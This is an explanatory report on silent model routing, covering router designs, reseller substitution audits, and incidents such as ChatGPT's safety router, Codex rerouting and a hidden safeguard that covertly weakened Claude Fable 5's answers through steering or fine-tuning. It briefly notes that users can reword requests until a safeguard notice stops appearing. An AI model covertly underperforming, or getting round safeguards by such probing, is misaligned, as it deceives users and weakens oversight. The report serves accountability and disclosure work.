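# Silent model routing by AI providers: how it can be detected and what disclosure rules could require

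## What does it mean for a provider to serve a different model from the one named?

Silent model routing is the practice of answering a request with a different AI model from the one the user chose, without telling the user. Companies that sell access to AI usually offer several models at very different prices. They run the models on machines the customer never sees, and the returned text doesn't prove which model wrote it. The named model is the one the user selected or the provider says it is serving, and the served model is the one that produced the answer. A provider makes a substitution when the two differ and nobody tells the user.

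A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and software that computes with them. Providers charge for its use by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a seller might substitute another model because prices differ widely. Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in November 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 and $0.50. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 12 cents on Fable and 0.15 cents on Haiku at its starting prices, an eighty-fold difference. Anthropic's own costs may be well below its prices, but for a reseller, a company that passes requests to models it did not build, these prices are roughly its costs.

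Every answer also involves some chance. To write the next token, the model computes a score z for each candidate. The software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature, and draws one candidate according to those probabilities. A low temperature makes the top-scoring token almost certain, and a high one gives the others a better chance. The same model can therefore answer a question well one time and badly the next, so one poor answer is weak evidence of a swap. Customers cannot always remove the randomness. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

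### The path of a request

A person using an app picks a model from a menu, while a developer's program names the model in a request it sends to an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. The network address that receives the request is called an endpoint. Apps also add their own material before the request reaches the model, notably a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users rarely see.

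A provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name if it is an alias, a pointer that the provider can move to a newer version at any time. Other names identify one fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" as a dated version and "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. A name without a date is not always an alias. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with its 4.6 generation, and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, and advises most developers of live applications to use a specific stable model instead.

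When a customer buys through a reseller, the reseller chooses where to send the request. OpenRouter, a large gateway that documents its methods, compares the companies hosting the requested model on price, speed and reliability, and tries another host if one fails. The model stays the same unless the customer has listed acceptable alternatives. Other resellers are less open. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to restricted models without documenting where requests go. Eleven of them ran on open-source software that puts many companies' models behind one common format. A seller using such software can redirect a request to a different company's model, and the customer's program will still receive an answer in the format it expects.

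The provider next runs safety checks. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are automated checks for dangerous requests, on everything sent to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger one, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. In Anthropic's apps, some flagged requests then go to a less capable model. Certain biology questions, for example, move from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Passing a blocked request to a second model is called a fallback. In the API, the developer instead receives a refusal, and a second model answers only if the developer has asked for that in advance. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in a conversation that has fallen back may go straight to the second model for about an hour.

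Software called a router may then select a model or a group of servers for each request. Popular models run as many copies on many machines, and a request can also go to the wrong servers by accident. InfoQ (2025) described one such routing bug at Anthropic, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.

The answer comes with a token count and, on many APIs, a field naming the model. Anthropic uses that field to name the model that produced the message, even after a fallback. But whoever sends the answer controls the field, so a dishonest reseller can fill in the name the customer expects.

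### Four changes that users call a downgrade

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines honest service mathematically. It treats a model as a probability distribution P(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. A provider is honest if its endpoint's distribution equals that of the specified model, P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x), for all the prompts that users send. If the two differ for some prompts, that counts as a substitution. The definition is exact but very broad, because a provider can change the distribution while still serving the named model.

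In the clearest case, the provider serves a model with different weights. Cai and colleagues list a smaller member of the same family (8 billion weights in place of 70 billion), a model from a different family, and a variant with extra training. Such a replacement can be hard to notice on moderately difficult work. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that one reseller appeared to be serving in its place. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 14.44% and 3.33% on competition mathematics.

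Quantization keeps the same model but stores its weights less precisely. Providers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 8 bits it takes up about 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35, so it needs fewer or smaller chips. Rounding every weight slightly shifts the model's token probabilities and can hurt quality on some prompts. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision, and one of the labels is "unknown". Customers who set no filter may be served any of these precisions under the same model name.

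People disagree about whether a quantized copy is a different model. Cai and colleagues count it as a substitute, whereas OpenRouter treats it as a variant of the same model. Much depends on what the seller said, because a customer who sees only a model's name will reasonably expect it to perform like the model its developer tested, while one who knows the precision can take it into account when judging the price.

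A provider can also keep the weights and their precision the same but change how the model works on a problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting for reasoning effort limits how much of this they do. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max"; lower ones give faster answers and use fewer tokens. Developers using the API can usually set the level, while in an app the maker picks the default. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium and announced the change inside the product. It reversed the change a month later after users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. The company also found that a line in the system prompt asking for shorter replies had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes both effects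 to the product, and the API was unaffected. Lower effort saves money for customers who pay by the token, but under a flat subscription the saving goes to the provider.

Drift is a change over time in how the model behind an unchanged name behaves. Moving an alias is one cause. Anthropic warns that even fixed versions can show minor differences, because its router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change while the weights stay the same. Drift can be an improvement. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had weakened GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

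A customer who sees only answers will struggle to tell these changes apart. Zhang and colleagues sent medical exam questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's own API and through three resellers. Accuracy was 83.82% at Google and about 37% at each reseller, yet an identity test matched all three resellers' endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply cut, but the accuracy gap alone can't confirm this.

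### What the provider promised, and what it told the user

Some products promise no particular model. OpenRouter sells an "auto" option in which software chooses a model for each prompt. A customer who selects it has asked for a suitable answer at a reasonable price and left the choice of model to the seller. Even if the answer is poor, the seller has not misrepresented where it came from. The same holds for "chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as the latest model in ChatGPT, because customers who choose it have agreed to the model changing. A provider that sells access to a named, fixed version and then serves something else does misrepresent the source, even if the substitute works equally well.

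An essay in GMagazine distinguishes buying a named model from buying a capability. Replacing the model breaks an agreement to supply a named model, but it can satisfy an agreement to supply a capability. To buy a capability, the parties need to agree on how to measure it, and "frontier quality" is much harder to define than a version number. The seller of a product that selects models automatically can still break a promise, for example by guaranteeing a minimum model and then using a weaker one.

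Providers disclose switches to different degrees. After a fallback, Anthropic's apps show the user a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The API returns the same information in fields that the developer's program has to read, so the developer's own users may never see it. OpenRouter explains differences in precision in its documentation, which informs only the customers who read it. A switch is silent when the provider gives no notice. For example, Anthropic's first policy for Claude Fable 5 was to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the company replaced this policy with a visible fallback after an outcry.

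That case also shows that a provider with a safety motive may still not disclose the switch. Customers most often suspect that the motive is cost. Capacity is another motive. When the servers for one model are full, a provider can send requests to a less busy model. Cai and colleagues accept that a provider may do this without bad intent, but they still regard an undisclosed swap as breaking an implicit contract with the user. A provider can instead be honest and report the overload. OpenAI and Anthropic both return an error when overloaded, and Anthropic's API fallback applies only to safety refusals.

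Outsiders can rarely establish why a provider switched models, but they can check what it charged. After a disclosed fallback, Anthropic bills the second model's answer at that model's rates. A seller that silently substitutes a cheaper model and charges for the named one keeps the difference.

### Who is harmed

Users lose money when they pay for one model and get a cheaper one. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, one reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the identity test matched its model to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, and the test matched its model to Qwen2.5-7B. These matches are probabilistic and do not prove which model ran. Across 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect. Users also can't judge how far to trust an answer. Someone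 who chose a strong model for a medical question has no reason to double-check the answer as they would a weak model's.

A developer might run a thousand trial cases on one model, adjust the prompts until the results are good enough, and then release the product. If another model answers the customers, the trial results no longer describe the product. Partial substitution, in which the provider swaps only a fraction of requests, makes this worse because the failures look like scattered faults, and the developer will probably look for the cause in the product's own code. If the provider discloses a fallback model, the developer can test it beforehand. Anthropic's API, for example, accepts a list of up to three fallback models.

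Serving researchers a different model can also mislead people who never used the service. A paper that reports how GPT-5 behaves is wrong if another model produced the outputs, and its readers cannot see the error. Zhang and colleagues found shadow API endpoints in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They began with 92 projects that called language models through an API, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and 21 of these used at least one such endpoint. These figures count papers and projects that may have received a different model, not confirmed cases. The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, and some endpoints matched the official model on every check. But without a record of which model ran, neither a paper's authors nor its readers can tell which results are reliable.

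Safety studies that rely on resellers can make a model look more or less safe than it is. With one technique for getting around a model's safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a harmfulness score of 0.90 on Google's own API but about 0.67 through the resellers, so a study that used a reseller would have made it look safer. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored higher through a reseller than on the official API (0.04 against 0.02), although both scores were tiny. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, now records which model served each generation when a Claude model falls back to another, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The feature works only with Anthropic's own API and depends on the provider reporting the switch.

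## How do routers choose a model, and how much do they save?

Routers are software that picks a model for each request. Companies openly use them to avoid paying a strong model's price for questions a cheaper one can handle, but a provider could use the same software to substitute models secretly. The two main designs are cascades and predictive routers. A cascade sends the request to the cheaper model first, then to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. A predictive router picks a model based on the prompt, before any model has answered.

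### Cascades

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an early cascade out of commercial models. They calculated that a small business answering 360,000 customer questions a month with GPT-4 would pay about $21,200, at a time when prices differed as much as a hundredfold between models. Their cascade handles each question in four steps:

1. The software sends the question to the first model on a list, usually a cheap one.
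2. A scorer, a much smaller model trained on questions with known answers, reads the question and the answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how reliable the answer is.
3. If the score is above the threshold for that model, the user gets the answer.
4. If not, the software sends the question to the next model. The last model's answer goes to the user whatever its quality.

In one worked example, a cascade of models read financial headlines and predicted whether the price of gold would go up or down. It accepted an answer from GPT-J, a small open model, only if the answer scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, another small model, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. An optimizer had picked the models, their order and the thresholds to get the highest accuracy for a fifth of GPT-4's cost. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4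 because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right.

Chen and colleagues also reported savings of up to 98% with no loss of accuracy. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains the two figures as different operating points of the same system. Both figures use prices from March 2023. The headline task allowed only four answers, which probably made them much easier to score than answers in open-ended chat.

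When a cascade escalates a hard question, it needs a complete run of the strong model on top of the weak one, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out. The user waits for both runs and the provider pays for both, so the savings shrink when the weak model often fails.

### Predictive routers

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, avoided the double payment by choosing a model in advance. Their main training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. From about 65,000 such comparisons, the router learned to estimate P(strong wins | q), the probability that the strong model's answer to a prompt q would beat the weak model's. It sends the prompt to the weak model if

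P(strong wins | q) < α

and to the strong model otherwise. The operator sets α, the threshold, between 0 and 1. A higher α sends more prompts to the weak model.

Many other routers predict each model's accuracy and weigh it against cost. They pick the model with the highest Q − λC, where Q is the predicted chance of a correct answer, C is the predicted cost, and λ is a penalty that the operator chooses. With two models, this means using the weak one whenever

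Q_strong − Q_weak < λ(C_strong − C_weak).

The router compares the predicted loss of quality from using the weak model with a threshold. If it predicts that the strong model will be right 92% of the time and the weak one 88%, the predicted loss is 4 percentage points. The router would then send the prompt to the weak model if the threshold were 5 points, and to the strong one if it were 3.

Ong and colleagues measured this trade-off with GPT-4 as the strong model, at about $24.70 per million tokens, and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, at $0.24. The table shows how their best router performed on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions graded by another AI model. The quality gap is the difference between the two models' scores. The costs are calculated from the prices, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

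| Share of the quality gap recovered | Requests sent to GPT-4 | Average cost per million tokens | Cost of the same quality with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $24.70 | $24.70 |
| 80% | 31.3% | $7.90 | $19.34 |
| 50% | 13.4% | $3.52 | $12.23 |
| 0% | 0% | $0.24 | $0.24 |

Mixtral's score was already close to GPT-4's, so recovering half the gap between them was enough to reach 95% of GPT-4's score. The researchers described this as a 3.66-fold saving, but their baseline was a router that assigns prompts at random. Compared with using GPT-4 for every prompt, the saving is about sevenfold, at slightly lower quality.

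The results were weaker on other tests. Compared with random routing, the saving was 1.41-fold on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) at 92% of GPT-4's score, and 1.49-fold on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) at 87%. Routers trained only on the Arena votes did little better than random routing on either test, and some did worse. Adding other training data, including about 1,500 questions from MMLU itself, improved them. Running the router added at most 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4's answers.

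### What routing and substitution save

Suppose a strong model costs $10 per million tokens and a weak one $1, and a router sends 60% of traffic to the weak one. The average cost is 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $1 = $4.60, which is 54% less than using the strong model for everything. A cascade runs the weak model on every request, so if it accepted 60% of the weak model's answers, it would cost $1 + 0.4 × $10 = $5.00, plus the cost of the scorer.

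Moving a fraction f of the traffic from the strong model to the weak one saves f × (1 − C_weak/C_strong) of the bill, where C is each model's cost per token. The fraction has to be measured in tokens rather than requests, because if the router keeps long requests on the strong model, the 60% of requests it moves may account for much less than 60% of the cost.

If the strong model costs $10 per million tokens and the weak one costs $1, a provider that secretly moves 10% of its traffic to the weak model pays an average of 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1 = $9.10, a saving of 9%. On a billion tokens, that is $900 out of $10,000. The customer may see very little change, since average accuracy falls by only one percentage point if the weak model is right 10 points less often. A good router could make the fall even smaller by picking the requests on which the two models are most likely to do equally well.

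### Why routers misjudge hard prompts

Routers are far from perfect at choosing models. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and compared them with an oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. Even the best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The leading methods were nearly tied, and one that only looks up similar past prompts did about as well as far more elaborate ones.

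Most of the shortfall came from hard prompts, those that only a few of the available models answered correctly. On one benchmark, they made up 13% of prompts but 64% of the shortfall. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are better on average and learn little about individual prompts. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-tuned text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

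The wording of a prompt often gives little sign of how hard it is, so routers rely on its topic instead. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 prompts from 17 benchmarks. Most routers sent nearly all the prompts from one benchmark to the same model, although some of those prompts were much harder than others. A hard question on a usually easy topic can therefore go to the weak model. None of the routers beat random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. The worst was 10.5 points less accurate than random choice. Only one came within the margin of error, and the researchers had fitted that one to their own training data.

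Even with better predictions, a router that counts only correct answers and cost will tend to send the hardest prompts to the weak model, because the strong model has little advantage on them. In a standard model of test results, a system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one 0, the strong model is 46 percentage points more likely to be right at difficulty 1, but only 4 points more likely at difficulty 5, where both will probably fail. Wang and colleagues think most users would still want the stronger model to try, but they acknowledge that this is a judgment.

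*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) recommends telling users when no available model is confident, rather than silently passing on the small model's wrong answer. Its example is a question about which biome has cold winters and pine forests. Both models chose taiga, but the benchmark's answer key gives deciduous forests, so their answers were counted as wrong. Taiga is the usual answer, so the key is probably mistaken, and some prompts that count as hard in these studies may just have incorrect answer keys.

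A router can choose models better if it uses more than the prompt's text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, to predict whether it would succeed. Routing on these predictions matched the best single model's performance on a set of competition math problems at 70% lower cost. The activations also showed that what is difficult for a model differs from what is difficult for people. A company can route this way among models it runs itself, but a reseller of closed models cannot because it has no access to their activations.

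It is unclear how far such gains carry over to other prompts. Wang and colleagues also built a router that used activations, but it was no more accurate than choosing at random between the same two models. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data, even when cost was ignored. All these studies rely on benchmarks, which may not resemble ordinary traffic.

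Much of the saving may come from finding a good cheap model rather than from routing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less. With such a small score gap, a router can improve little on using Flash for every query, and users would find it hard to notice if a provider secretly replaced Opus 5 with Flash.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI made routing the default in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users would no longer need to choose the right model for a task. GPT-5 was a group of models. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, gpt-5-main was a fast model for most questions and gpt-5-thinking was a slower reasoning model for harder ones. Each had a mini version that took over when a user reached a usage limit. Developers using the API could call the thinking model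 or its smaller versions directly.

OpenAI's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The company did not list cost or server load among the signals. GitHub is more open about capacity. Its *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a router that chooses based on both the complexity of a request and which models are available at that moment.

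*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the switching system malfunctioned at launch. Because several models shared one name, a user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether GPT-5 itself was weak or the router had picked the wrong model. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT at launch. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint on Reddit. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some people had used the old models as therapists and friends. Much of the anger was therefore about losing a particular model rather than routing, although keeping the old models would have let users avoid the router.

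OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and brought back GPT-4o. Sam Altman, its chief executive, expected most people to stay with Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and its cheapest subscription, Go, to reasoning models. Their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose otherwise. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of the more expensive reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. It also reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because people preferred quick answers to better ones.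 Cost and speed both favored the change, and the published figures don't show which mattered more.

For paying users, OpenAI withdrew the router in stages. It moved Auto into a settings menu in March 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In June, a user who selected Instant could still get the Thinking model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*). Company administrators could also lower the quality of Auto's choices for staff by having it use the smaller "Thinking mini" for requests that needed reasoning (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits*).

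In August OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and reasoned answers on its Plus and Pro plans. Its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that asking for more thought should no longer feel like switching to a different model. On 14 September OpenAI stopped switching automatically from Instant to Thinking on those plans, but it can still switch for safety reasons.

### How ChatGPT selects a model now

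As of late November 2026, most paying users choose a thinking level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that in updated accounts, "Latest" means GPT-6.2 at every level from Instant to Extra High. The Pro level uses GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while Instant is selected, which may use up the customer's reasoning allowance. Users can control this with the "Higher intelligence" setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Most Enterprise and Edu workspaces no longer have automatic reasoning, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says older models may still reroute requests for safety or personal finance features.

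Reaching a usage limit can still change the model. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. For users who reach a Thinking limit, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". Between March and July 2026, OpenAI introduced three mini models as fallbacks for users who reached their limits. It named them in the release notes but left them out of the menu where users pick a model.

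A user who reads OpenAI's release notes and help page may still not learn which model is answering. In October, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that free users would get GPT-6 Luna, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them in late November. The rollout may have been incomplete, or one of the pages may have been out of date.

### What a router's log can contain

A provider can tell users that it switched models only if it recorded the switch. Routing already produces much of the information needed for this record, but what can be logged depends on the router's design.

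| Information | Cascade | Predictive router |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Basis for the choice | A score for each answer, and the threshold | An estimate for the prompt, and the threshold |
| Weak model's answer when the strong model replies | Yes | No, the weak model never ran |
| Strong model's answer when the weak model replies | No | No |

When the weak model answers a prompt, the provider has no answer from the strong model to compare it with. The log therefore contains at best a prediction of how much quality the user lost (last row), which limits what the provider can disclose. The provider can estimate the real loss by sending a random sample of prompts to both models and comparing the answers.

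A useful log entry would also give the time, the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the number of tokens and the reason for the switch. Providers already need some of this information. A company has to count use of each model to bill by the token or enforce a limit on one model. It has to know which model users switched from to train a router on their manual switches, as OpenAI did. But the provider may be unable to work out the reason for a switch later if the software doesn't record at the time whether it acted on a usage limit, an overloaded server, a safety check or a low difficulty estimate.

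The log also records only the router's decisions. If the router sends a request to a server labeled as the strong model, but that server runs a quantized copy or a different model, the log will still show the strong model.

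## When have providers been found serving something else?

AI labs have several times sent users' requests to a different model, usually for safety reasons, and have acknowledged it when users objected. The resellers that researchers have tested disclosed nothing, so almost all the evidence about them comes from those tests.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that the replies read differently when they wrote about their feelings, and worked out that a GPT-5 model was answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router that switched models for individual messages. He added that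 ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but users had to suspect a particular switch before they could ask about it. The company had restored GPT-4o only a month earlier, after complaints following the launch of the GPT-5 router, so people who selected GPT-4o probably cared a good deal about getting it. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

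### Codex requests flagged as possible hacking

In February 2026, a subscriber using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, chose GPT-5.3-Codex but got GPT-5.2, according to the subscriber's post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026). Codex had worked normally since the morning, then became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that OpenAI's server had labeled the model "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

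OpenAI was running automated checks for dangerous cybersecurity work and moving flagged users to the older model. A thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company's explanation. Users could verify their identity to regain access, and OpenAI planned to notify users in every version of Codex when it rerouted them. It also acknowledged that a bug had made the checks flag too many requests. A later comment under the Hacker News post reports that the switching returned even though the user was verified.

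The log records the model name OpenAI's server reported for one request, so it does not show how many people were affected. It does show that the server sent the correct model name to the user's computer while Codex displayed no warning. OpenAI therefore did not need a new way of identifying the model to add a notice.

When the same kind of check flagged a developer's API activity, OpenAI returned an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of substituting a model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still describes this rule for the API models OpenAI considers riskiest, and notes that Codex has different safeguards. OpenAI can temporarily cut off a whole organization if the developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. It acknowledges that the checks will sometimes flag legitimate security research. An error is more disruptive than a silent switch, but a developer's program can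 respond to it, for instance by warning the user or pausing the job.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible safeguards for some topics and a hidden one for another. The visible safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request on one of these topics, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user was notified. Anthropic explained this in its launch post and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

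Anthropic did not mention the hidden safeguard in its launch post and described it only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to that wording, the safeguard would not be visible to the user, and Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, instead of falling back to another model.

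Anthropic listed three methods for weakening the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones loaded on top of the original model.

With the first two methods, Fable's own weights would still produce the answer, so the label "Claude Fable 5" would have been true. Whether it would have been true with the third is less clear, because Cai and colleagues count a variant with extra training as a substitute. All three methods would fail their broader definition of honest service, since each changes the probabilities of the model's answers. Users would not have learned about any of these methods under a rule that only required providers to name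 the model.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1) would have received weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been at least 3%. Almost every other organization would have found nothing wrong, even with careful testing on its own work.

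The hidden safeguard became widely known because people read the system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. The next day, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. According to the revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, flagged requests about frontier AI development now fall back to an Opus model, as flagged requests on the other topics do. The card describes the earlier version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and discloses that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

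### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable might speed up other companies' development of dangerous AI systems without comparable safeguards, though it acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that automatic enforcement would stop the developers most willing to break the rule.

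Anthropic gave a separate reason for secrecy, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed that a hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, so it could release Fable sooner and wrongly flag very few people. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

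The argument has some force, because when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. More people would then get a weaker model for harmless work. But under the hidden system, someone wrongly flagged would have received a worse answer and had no reason to reword the question, complain or try another company's model. Anthropic would also have missed complaints that could reveal its mistakes.

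Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote on social media that Anthropic had underhandedly taken away his access, and called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, worried that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their work.

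Making the safeguard visible dealt with the complaint about secrecy but did little about Howard's complaint over who may use the model for what. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

### What a visible fallback costs the user

The system card gives some idea of how much quality users lose through an open fallback. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to vetted partners. In 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, a safety refusal switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%.

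Fable kept only 1.6 points of Mythos's 5.3-point lead over Opus, although it had completed nearly four-fifths of the trials itself. The safeguards may have interrupted the tasks on which the stronger model helps most. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because each model attempted only 89 different tasks and each score could easily vary by a point or two by chance. The benchmark triggered fallbacks far more often than ordinary use did, so a typical customer would lose less.

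### Claude's present fallback rules

Anthropic has kept visible fallback for its newer models, but the rules differ by model and topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives these rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

| Flagged topic | If the user chose Opus 5 | If the user chose Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
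| Higher-risk biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain frontier AI development work | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Claude blocks the request | Claude blocks the request |

The app shows the notice, labels the answer, and changes the model menu to the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back, but Claude may fall back again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

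Automatic switching is on by default in the apps, but users can turn it off in the settings. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

Anthropic charges for the fallback answer at the rates of the model that wrote it, but the customer may also pay for the request that the first model refused. If a check blocks the request before Claude has written anything, the refusal is free for cybersecurity but charged for biology or frontier AI development. Anthropic says that charging discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. If a check interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays the first model's rates for the input and the partial answer. Anthropic gives a credit for some of the cost of having the second model process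 the conversation again.

### DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro

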